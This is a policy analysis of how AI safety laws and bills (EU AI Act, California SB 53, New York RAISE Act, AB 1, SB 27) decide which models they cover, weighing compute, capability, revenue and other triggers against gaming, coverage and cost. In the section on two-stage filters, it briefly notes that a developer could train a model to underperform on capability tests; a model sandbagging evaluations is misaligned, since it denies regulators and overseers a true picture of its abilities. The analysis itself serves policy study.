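# Which AI systems should safety rules cover? Data, activity, customer and capability triggers compared

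## What a trigger is, and the three tests it must pass

An AI safety rule is a legal requirement meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, such as a duty to test a system before release or to report accidents to a government. Every such rule has a trigger, which is the condition that determines whether a system or company must obey, and an obligation, which is what those who meet the condition must do. For example, an American law on children's products applies to products intended for children aged 12 or under (the trigger) and allows no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach (the obligation).

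Lawmakers can change a rule's trigger without changing its obligations, or the reverse. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois modelled its July 2026 law largely on earlier laws in California and New York but added a heavier obligation, compulsory safety audits by outsiders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares AI laws and bills and finds that their approaches to governance converge while their scope differs.

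A rule's trigger and its duties can concern different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a single large model could bring a company under a rule whose duties extend to the whole company, including its defences against sabotage by its own staff.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reviewed existing definitions of "AI" and concluded that lawmakers should not use any of them to trigger a rule. The definitions are vague, and they cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. He suggested basing triggers instead on how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do.

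### Four triggers

A data trigger depends on the kind or amount of data that goes into a system or passes through it. For example, the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, requires organisations that process sensitive personal data "on a large scale" to formally assess the risks to the people concerned.

An activity trigger depends on what someone does. San Francisco and Boston have banned their police from using facial recognition. The same software falls outside the ban when it unlocks a phone.

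A customer trigger depends on who buys or uses a product, or on how many people do. For example, whether the law on lead in children's products applies depends on the age of the user, and part of the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, as measured by tests. Even where engineers agree on how to measure a capability, people will dispute where to set the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example. American energy-efficiency rules cover "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small, and lost.

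Rules often combine triggers. Schuett gives the example of a rule for facial recognition systems trained with a particular method and used by police.

### Training compute, a stand-in for capability

The AI rules that have drawn the most attention concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of these rules use a compute threshold, a set amount of arithmetic used to train the model, rather than a direct test of capability.

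Training a model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, as the model works through a mass of data. Each adjustment takes many small calculations. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total for the whole process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the arithmetic for one Nvidia A100, a chip that AI developers have used widely. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of non-stop work comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate 10,000 chips would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the line in several American measures, and a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵, the line in the EU's AI Act. (The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second, and some policy papers do confuse them.)

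A compute threshold is a capability trigger, even though training is an activity. Lawmakers use compute to estimate what a model can do, and are not worried about the computation itself. In the EU's AI Act, the legal category is models with "high impact capabilities", and training above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The law firm Davis Polk similarly reads California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as treating compute as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk. A rule on using AI to carry out AI research would be an activity trigger, since the worry there is the activity itself.

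Compute is thus an easily measured proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each relationship is only approximate, and the imprecision accumulates, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk even as they defend its use.

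Some industries write the risk itself into their rules. American aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say they would like AI regulation to move in that direction, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base rules on. Capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to assess than risk itself.

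When a trigger can be measured also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can evaluate the finished model only after training and count its users only after release. A test of the finished model therefore comes too late to trigger a duty to guard the training run against theft.

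### Size tests

A size test is a condition on the company, such as its revenue, headcount or research budget. Many older laws use size tests. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from some record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets.

Lawmakers can add a company size test to any of the four triggers. Joining the two with "and" narrows the covered group. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for developers that pass the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. Joining them with "or" widens the group. A size test can also stand alone, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Size is a fair guide to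 which companies can afford to comply, but a weaker guide to danger, since a fairly small company can build a powerful model.

### Gaming, coverage and cost

A good trigger is hard to game, catches the dangerous cases and little else, and does not cost too much. Each of these criteria can be expressed as a quantity.

Gaming a rule means moving outside it without reducing the danger it is meant to address. The measure is how much the cheapest way of doing this costs compared with obeying the rule. If gaming costs less, some companies will do it. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI, cite an example from finance. American institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so people split large payments into smaller ones. They still move the same amount of money, and splitting it costs them almost nothing.

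A developer that keeps its methods the same and trains with less compute to avoid a rule is not gaming it. The model will generally be weaker, as Heim and Koessler observe, so the danger falls too. But a developer can game the rule by undercounting its compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that if developers may leave repeated calculations and abandoned training branches out of the total, they can hide a substantial part of their work. Reporting a false figure may be even easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

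Coverage has two measures, under-inclusion (the share of dangerous systems that the trigger misses) and over-inclusion (the share of harmless systems that it catches). "Dangerous" here means capable of the harm that the particular rule is meant to prevent, so a trigger may have good coverage for biased hiring software but poor coverage for systems that help with biological weapons.

Cost also has two parts:

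total cost = (systems covered × cost of complying for each) + (systems that must check × cost of checking each)

Finding out whether a rule applies costs a company money, even if it turns out to be exempt. For SB 53, the law firm Nelson Mullins advises a company to catalogue every foundation model (a large general-purpose model) it has trained, fine-tuned or modified, estimate the cumulative compute, and then work out its revenue with affiliates included. Vague wording adds to the cost, because some companies will comply with a rule that never applied to them, and others will break one without knowing it.

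### An invented case

In this made-up example, 1,000 companies each have one AI system, and 10 of those systems are dangerous. A legislature is choosing between two triggers. Under trigger A, each company looks up a figure in its own records. Under trigger B, each company tests its system in a laboratory. Complying with the rule costs $1 million per system under either trigger.

| | Trigger A: figure from records | Trigger B: laboratory test |
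|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems missed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Harmless systems caught | 14 of 990 (1.4%) | 42 of 990 (4.2%) |
| Systems covered | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of complying | $20 million | $50 million |
| Cost of checking all 1,000 | $1 million ($1,000 each) | $50 million ($50,000 each) |
| Total cost | $21 million | $100 million |
| Cheapest way out, per system | $3 million | $200,000 |

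Trigger B misses half as many dangerous systems as trigger A, but A is cheaper, burdens fewer harmless companies and is harder to game. Neither is better on all three tests, so the choice depends on how much damage a missed system would do. Moving from A to B costs an extra $79 million and catches two more dangerous systems, or about $40 million for each. That is worth paying if a legislature expects a missed system to do $1 billion of damage, but not if it expects $10 million.

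Harmless systems also make up most of the covered group under both triggers (14 of 20 under A and 42 of 50 under B). Dangerous systems are so rare in this example that they are outnumbered even when a trigger wrongly covers only a small share of the 990 harmless ones.

The comparison so far assumes that no company tries to avoid the trigger. Under A none would, because avoiding it costs three times as much as complying. Under B, avoiding it costs only a fifth as much as complying. If half of the covered companies avoided B, whether their systems were dangerous or harmless, it would catch only four of the ten dangerous systems, fewer than A, and the companies would already have spent $50 million on testing. A trigger that is cheap to avoid can therefore catch far fewer dangerous systems than its coverage on paper suggests.

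The legislature might also use both triggers in sequence. Heim and Koessler recommend something similar for real models, with compute as a first filter and capability tests for the models that pass it. In the invented case, only the 20 systems that A picks out would be tested in the laboratory. If the two triggers' errors are independent and nobody games either trigger, the total cost drops to about $7 million and hardly any harmless systems have to comply. But the rules would miss about five of the ten dangerous systems, because the four that A misses are never tested and the laboratory fails to detect roughly one more.

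For real AI rules, we don't have all the numbers that an invented case supplies. The text of a law shows where the line is, and a count of the models above it shows how many are covered, but neither shows which of those models are dangerous. Experiments can test whether a benchmark or dataset identifies the dangerous ones, though usually in a laboratory where no company stands to lose money on the result. The longest record of gaming comes from older rules outside AI, whose targets have had years to adapt, and judging whether AI developers would behave the same way takes some theory. Audits and court cases document what companies did under rules about uses and customers, but mostly for harms quite unlike those that frontier laws address. Cost estimates measure the expense of compliance but give little information about its benefits. The frontier laws themselves would be the best source of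 evidence on all three tests, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

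## How laws and bills draw the line: a comparison of the texts

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators in California and Washington have drafted more. Nearly all of these texts use a compute threshold. They differ more in what kind of model the threshold applies to, whose computing counts towards it, how large the company has to be, and who can change the threshold later.

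The wording of a law shows whom it covers on paper, but not who complies. A company may miscount its compute, misread a definition or keep quiet about being covered.

| Law or bill | Coverage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier for general-purpose models | Models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can add others | Law; duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
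| California SB 53 | Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Law; in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some models distilled from them | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | California's definition | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
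| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition | Law since July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | California's definition | Discussion draft in the US House |
| California AB 1 | Threshold lowered to 10²⁵; heaviest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | Large frontier developers | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned versions | Vetoed in 2024 |

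The American texts have converged. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think tank comparison from August 2026, found that New York had switched to California's language and that Illinois and the federal draft matched it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes the three states' duties in common terms: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A close reading of California's text therefore explains much of the others.

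### Which kinds of model can count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its compute threshold only to a "foundation model", which it defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on weather records would fail the data condition, so the threshold would not apply to it, however much compute its training used.

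The EU's AI Act has a similar first step. It covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that display significant generality and can competently perform many distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test can still fall outside if it does only one narrow job. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

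The EU has two compute thresholds. Above 10²³ FLOP, the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

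### What counts towards the threshold

The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had exceeded that figure at the time.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can do some of a model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. The total also includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. So a developer can cross the line long after the first training run. If the original run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a year of reinforcement learning added 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model.

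The European total is broader in one respect, because an explanatory recital in the AI Act includes the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same developer could arrive at different totals under the two laws.

Both laws can apply before a model reaches the compute threshold. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has already used. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will.

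The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 treat unreleased models differently. The EU's definition leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so a company that never released its strongest model would still have duties under it. Larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or loss of control of the model.

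### How Europe goes beyond the number

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the provider must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 allows neither adjustment to its 10²⁶ threshold, so it covers a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁵.

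Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation likes this approach because the category stays small and changes as the technology advances. But a relative standard is a poor fit for some dangers. If a model released this year could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it could still do so in two years. By then far stronger models might exist, and the provider could argue that its model no longer matched the best. The think tank partly avoids this problem in its own proposal, which calls on Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address.

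When the Commission considers adding a model to the upper tier, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list mixes most of the kinds of trigger that other laws use one at a time:

| Annex XIII criterion | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Stand-in for capability |
| Quality or size of the training data | Data |
| Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Stand-in for capability |
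| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Data and capability |
| Results of benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Customer |
| Number of registered end-users | Customer |

Activity is missing. Nothing in the list concerns what people use the model for, which the Act handles separately.

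Annex XIII gives no weights for its criteria and, apart from the 10,000 business users, no figures. A provider can't avoid designation by keeping one number low, because the Commission can rely on the other criteria. The lack of fixed weights and thresholds also makes designation hard to predict. A provider can work out from its own records whether it has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't calculate how the Commission would weigh a high benchmark score against a small number of users. The Commission also has to act model by model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, so the Annex improves coverage only as far as officials notice the right models.

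### Modified and distilled models

Developers often start from an existing model, so a law has to specify whether someone who modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is therefore 10²³ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and about 6.7 × 10²⁵ for one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. A company could use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the second model without becoming its provider, even though that is six times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model.

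AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the vetoed California bill, sets a fixed threshold instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become a developer with full duties. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to test whether derivatives of its model posed an unreasonable risk. But the definition of a derivative included lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative of the old one.

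SB 53 sets no separate threshold for people who modify models, and its definitions support different answers about whether they are covered. The compute total for a frontier model includes the original training run, so a lightly modified copy of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would seem to be a frontier model as well. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. A company that downloads the model and adds 10²³ operations has itself used a two-thousandth of the total. The more natural reading is that the company has no obligations under the law, though the wording leaves room for argument.

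Distillation is a harder case. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. Because the student is a new model with its own parameters, rules on modified copies may not cover it.

New York's original RAISE Act addressed this gap by defining a frontier model as either one above 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. But its duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The act therefore covered a big laboratory that distilled its own model but not a start-up that distilled someone else's, even though the start-up's model met the definition. The Center for Data Innovation reports that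 the March 2026 amendments removed both the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. Since then, no enacted American frontier law has mentioned distillation in its definition of a frontier model.

### Cost, revenue and research spending

Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a training run had to be expensive as well as large to be covered. Whether a run of a given size meets a cost test depends on the price of computing. On the A100 chip, 10²⁶ operations take at least 89 million chip-hours. A run using that minimum would cost $178 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which meets a $100 million test, but only $89 million at $1, which does not. SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company would have made the estimate.

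SB 53 replaced the threshold based on the model's cost with one based on the company's revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

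A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares an owner with it. A corporation therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by placing its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The revenue test still gives odd results. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product to sell would have only the lighter duties, whatever it trained, while a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would have the heavier ones if it trained the same model.

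The California Legislature knew that a test of this kind would miss some cases. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it said that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

### Who can move the line

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more from each operation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027 and would have adjusted the bill's dollar amounts for inflation.

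Only California's legislature can currently change the definitions, but the state's Department of Technology will advise it. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Outside verification matters because the laws rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. The department must also take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where this is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

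### California's bills of December 2026

AB 1 would change the threshold without waiting for that process. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes it as strengthening SB 53 with new requirements, including state-assigned evaluators who would work inside large developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵, the same as the EU's.

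It would also change the size test, placing the strongest duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The investor-funded laboratory with no sales would then count as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording had used the same kind of measure, with a threshold of $1 billion. Research spending follows a company's AI work more closely than revenue does, but it is easier to dispute. Companies routinely report total revenue, whereas someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as spending on "frontier" research.

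SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, differs more in its duties than in its trigger. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that developers would have to publish monthly figures, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide their computing between safety research and advancing the technology. The bill would also limit the computing that developers can devote to self-improvement. It would therefore use compute to measure how much of this research a company does, whereas SB 53 uses compute as a proxy for a model's capability.

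Accounts differ on whom SB 27 would cover. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act to cap frontier AI compute* refers to large frontier developers, while *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, describes the targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories. A trigger based on rank, as in the second account, would always cover five companies, however fast the technology moved, but a company in fifth or sixth place would need to know its rivals' progress to know its own duties.

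Both bills are at the start of the legislative process, and legislators may rewrite the definitions. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. White notes that the same group of proposals includes a ban on selling sensitive personal data for AI training, which would be a data trigger aimed at privacy.

### Four invented systems

The differences in wording are easier to see when the laws are applied to particular cases. These four systems are made up.

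- **The large model** is a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, spends billions on research and used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, at a cost of several hundred million dollars.
- **The distilled model** comes from a start-up with $20 million in revenue, which trained it on the large model's answers. Training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $7 million.
- **The gene model** comes from a small biotechnology company. It learned only from genetic sequences, generates new ones, and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.
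- **The hiring tool** ranks job applicants' CVs. A software company made it by taking an old open language model, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and fine-tuning it with another 10²⁰.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | Upper tier | Heavier duties | Covered | Heaviest duties |
| Distilled model | Lower tier, unless the Commission adds it to the upper one | Not covered | Model meets the definition, start-up does not | Not covered |
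| Gene model | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hiring tool | Its maker is not a provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every text covers the large model, and small changes in wording wouldn't alter that, because the model's compute is five times the highest threshold and its developer's revenue is twenty times the revenue threshold in SB 53.

The result for the distilled model is the most troubling, because that model may be able to do much of what the large model can. In the EU, the start-up has to count the computing it used to generate the large model's answers. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of a word) it produces. If the large model uses 500 billion parameters at a time and generated a trillion tokens of training material, that adds 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 6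 × 10²⁴, still below the line. The much larger amount of computing used to train the large model doesn't count. The distilled model would enter the upper tier only through a Commission decision under Annex XIII, probably based on benchmark results.

The result in California would be much the same if the large model's own developer had made the distilled one. That company already has the heavier duties under SB 53, but the safety framework and transparency reports concern its frontier models, and a separately trained student with 5 × 10²⁴ operations isn't one. The student might count as a "substantially modified version" of the large model, but that would stretch the phrase. AB 1's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations wouldn't cover the student whichever company made it, since its training used only half that many.

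The gene model would fall outside SB 53 even if it were trained with 10²⁷ operations. It would still not meet the law's definition of a foundation model, because it learns from one kind of data and produces one kind of output. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply the Annex only to general-purpose models, and a model that produces only genetic sequences probably isn't one. To cover such a model, a legislature would need a separate data trigger, such as the 2023 executive order's lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

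The hiring tool is far below every threshold for frontier models. In the EU, its maker would have become the provider of the underlying model only if it had used more than 10²³ FLOP to modify that model, a thousand times what it used. Frontier laws have a purpose other than preventing discrimination, and the Center for Data Innovation argues that they should keep to it. Rules based on how people use a system, such as the EU's list of high-risk uses and Colorado's law on automated decisions, cover discrimination regardless of the model's age or size.

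## Arguments from theory: what each trigger encourages companies to do

Companies can read a law before they train a model, and some will change their plans to stay outside it. A company that would otherwise cross a legal line will stay below it when

cost of staying below < cost of complying

The cost of avoiding a rule includes profit lost on a weaker or smaller product, spending on lawyers and reorganised accounts, and any penalty the company risks. The net cost of complying includes staff, tests and delays, minus any benefit, such as customers' trust.

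Suppose complying costs $10 million. A developer that could stay below the threshold by training a slightly smaller model would do so if this lost it $4 million in sales, but would comply if it lost $30 million. Another developer might report a false figure. With a 5% chance of detection and a $20 million fine, lying has an expected cost of $1 million, a tenth of the cost of complying. To make lying cost more than complying, a legislature would have to raise the fine above $200 million or the chance of detection above 50%. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that few developers would take the risk, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would stand a good chance of being caught.

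This reasoning shows the direction in which a trigger pushes companies, but not how strongly. Theory alone can't predict how many companies would avoid a law, because that depends on what complying and avoiding would cost each company and on how many companies are near the boundary of what the law covers. Some companies will also comply out of conviction or concern for their reputation.

### One jump or several steps

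Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides cases in two. Two almost equally dangerous models can therefore fall on opposite sides of it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 developers plan models spread evenly from 0 to 100% above a compute threshold. Each percentage point a developer cuts from its plan costs it $200,000. In one version of the rule, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties costing $10 million. In the other, it takes on the same duties in five steps of $2 million each, at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% above the threshold.

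If the cost of compliance rises in a single jump at the threshold, a developer 1% above it can save $10 million by giving up $200,000. At $200,000 per percentage point, avoidance is profitable for every developer less than 50% above the threshold. If the cost rises in steps instead, dropping below the nearest step saves only $2 million, so avoidance is profitable only for developers less than 10 percentage points above a step.

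| | Single jump | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that cut their plans | 50 | 50 |
| Developers that escape the rule entirely | 50 | 10 |
| Average cut among those that cut | 25 points | 5 points |
| Developers that cut if avoidance also has a fixed cost of $3 million | 35 | 0 |

The same number of developers change their plans under both versions, but when duties rise in steps, most of them make small cuts and stay inside the rule. If avoidance also has a fixed cost, such as legal advice, steps can stop it altogether, because avoiding any single step saves less than that cost. The drawback is that a developer 15% above the threshold has only a fifth of the duties, even if its model is dangerous.

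Training a smaller model isn't gaming the rule, but if every duty begins at a single threshold, a developer just above it can escape them all by making its model very slightly less dangerous.

### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler defend a two-stage filter in which models that exceed a compute threshold undergo capability tests, which help determine the safety measures each model needs. Developers could drop early precautions, such as extra security, if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

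Cloud providers can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the model's code or data. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but they are expensive and easier to game. A developer can choose convenient tests, or train a model to do badly on tests of abilities it still has.

Transformer argues that without a first filter, every new model would need costly tests, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Start-ups would find the tests hardest to afford.

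Heim and Koessler also recommend lighter duties where the proxy is cruder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for duties such as registration, which harm a wrongly covered company mainly by adding some paperwork. Companies also have less to gain by avoiding light duties.

However, a developer deciding whether to cross the compute threshold will consider what the tests are likely to find. Suppose testing costs $1 million, and a bad result leads to safety measures costing $20 million. A developer that sees a 5% chance of a bad result expects to pay $2 million in total, while one that sees a 90% chance expects to pay $19 million. If staying below the threshold costs $5 million, only the second developer will do so. Developers that already suspect their models are dangerous therefore have the strongest reason to stay below the threshold.

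A developer can also escape the safety measures by whichever route is cheaper, because they apply only to a model that exceeds the compute threshold *and* gets a bad test result. If staying below the threshold costs $8 million and gaming the test costs $2 million, escape costs $2 million. If the rule applied to models that met *either* condition, the developer would have to do both, for $10 million.

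According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or models that performed as well as one could expect from that much compute in 2024. The final bill dropped the performance test and covered only models that both exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The draft would have been harder to avoid, but developers below the compute threshold would have had to estimate how well their models would perform.

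### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds should identify models for scrutiny, and capability thresholds should trigger safety measures, including a pause in development. Risk thresholds, which state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, should help set the capability thresholds.

For example, a regulator might decide that a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 1 in 1,000. If analysts expect five groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help, the model would be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 5,000. The capability threshold would then be the point where tests suggest the model gives more help than that.

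If the developer's own analysts assume one group instead of five, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000 for each group, and the model can give five times as much help. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds reward artificially low estimates. Setting the acceptable level in advance stops a company from accepting whatever risk it finds, but gives it more reason to understate the risk. Someone with no stake in the result would need to check the assumptions.

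### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that existing compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to advise policymakers.

Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly. Better data and training methods, and more compute at the time of use, let small models overtake larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number.

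Hooker also invokes Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Compute tracked capability fairly well when no law depended on it. A legal compute threshold gives developers a reason to improve capability in ways that don't count toward it, which weakens the link between compute and capability that the law relies on.

Developers already have a strong reason to use less compute, however. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10²⁶-operation training run would cost about $70 million. A method that halved the compute would save $35 million with or without a law. They therefore regard such methods as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. The distinction matters for judging how easily companies can game a threshold, but the threshold would miss a dangerous model below it in both cases.

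Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy, but reply that Hooker overlooks that they use it only as a first filter. The two sides still disagree about how many dangerous models that filter misses, and argument alone can't settle that.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of newly released models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year, whereas a percentile would cover a constant share. But developers would have to guess what their rivals were about to release, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold without becoming safer. An index would be harder to game than one number because a developer would have to keep several scores low at once.

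Choosing when to move a fixed threshold is also difficult. Heim and Koessler note that as training methods improve, a regulator has a reason to lower the threshold, since the same ability takes less compute. The regulator also has a reason to raise it, since more small companies and academics can train models that cross it.

### What counts as training compute

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both count the compute used for fine-tuning, but Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a lot of data. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. Fine-tuning also happens repeatedly, often at other companies, so recounting the compute for every version would be burdensome.

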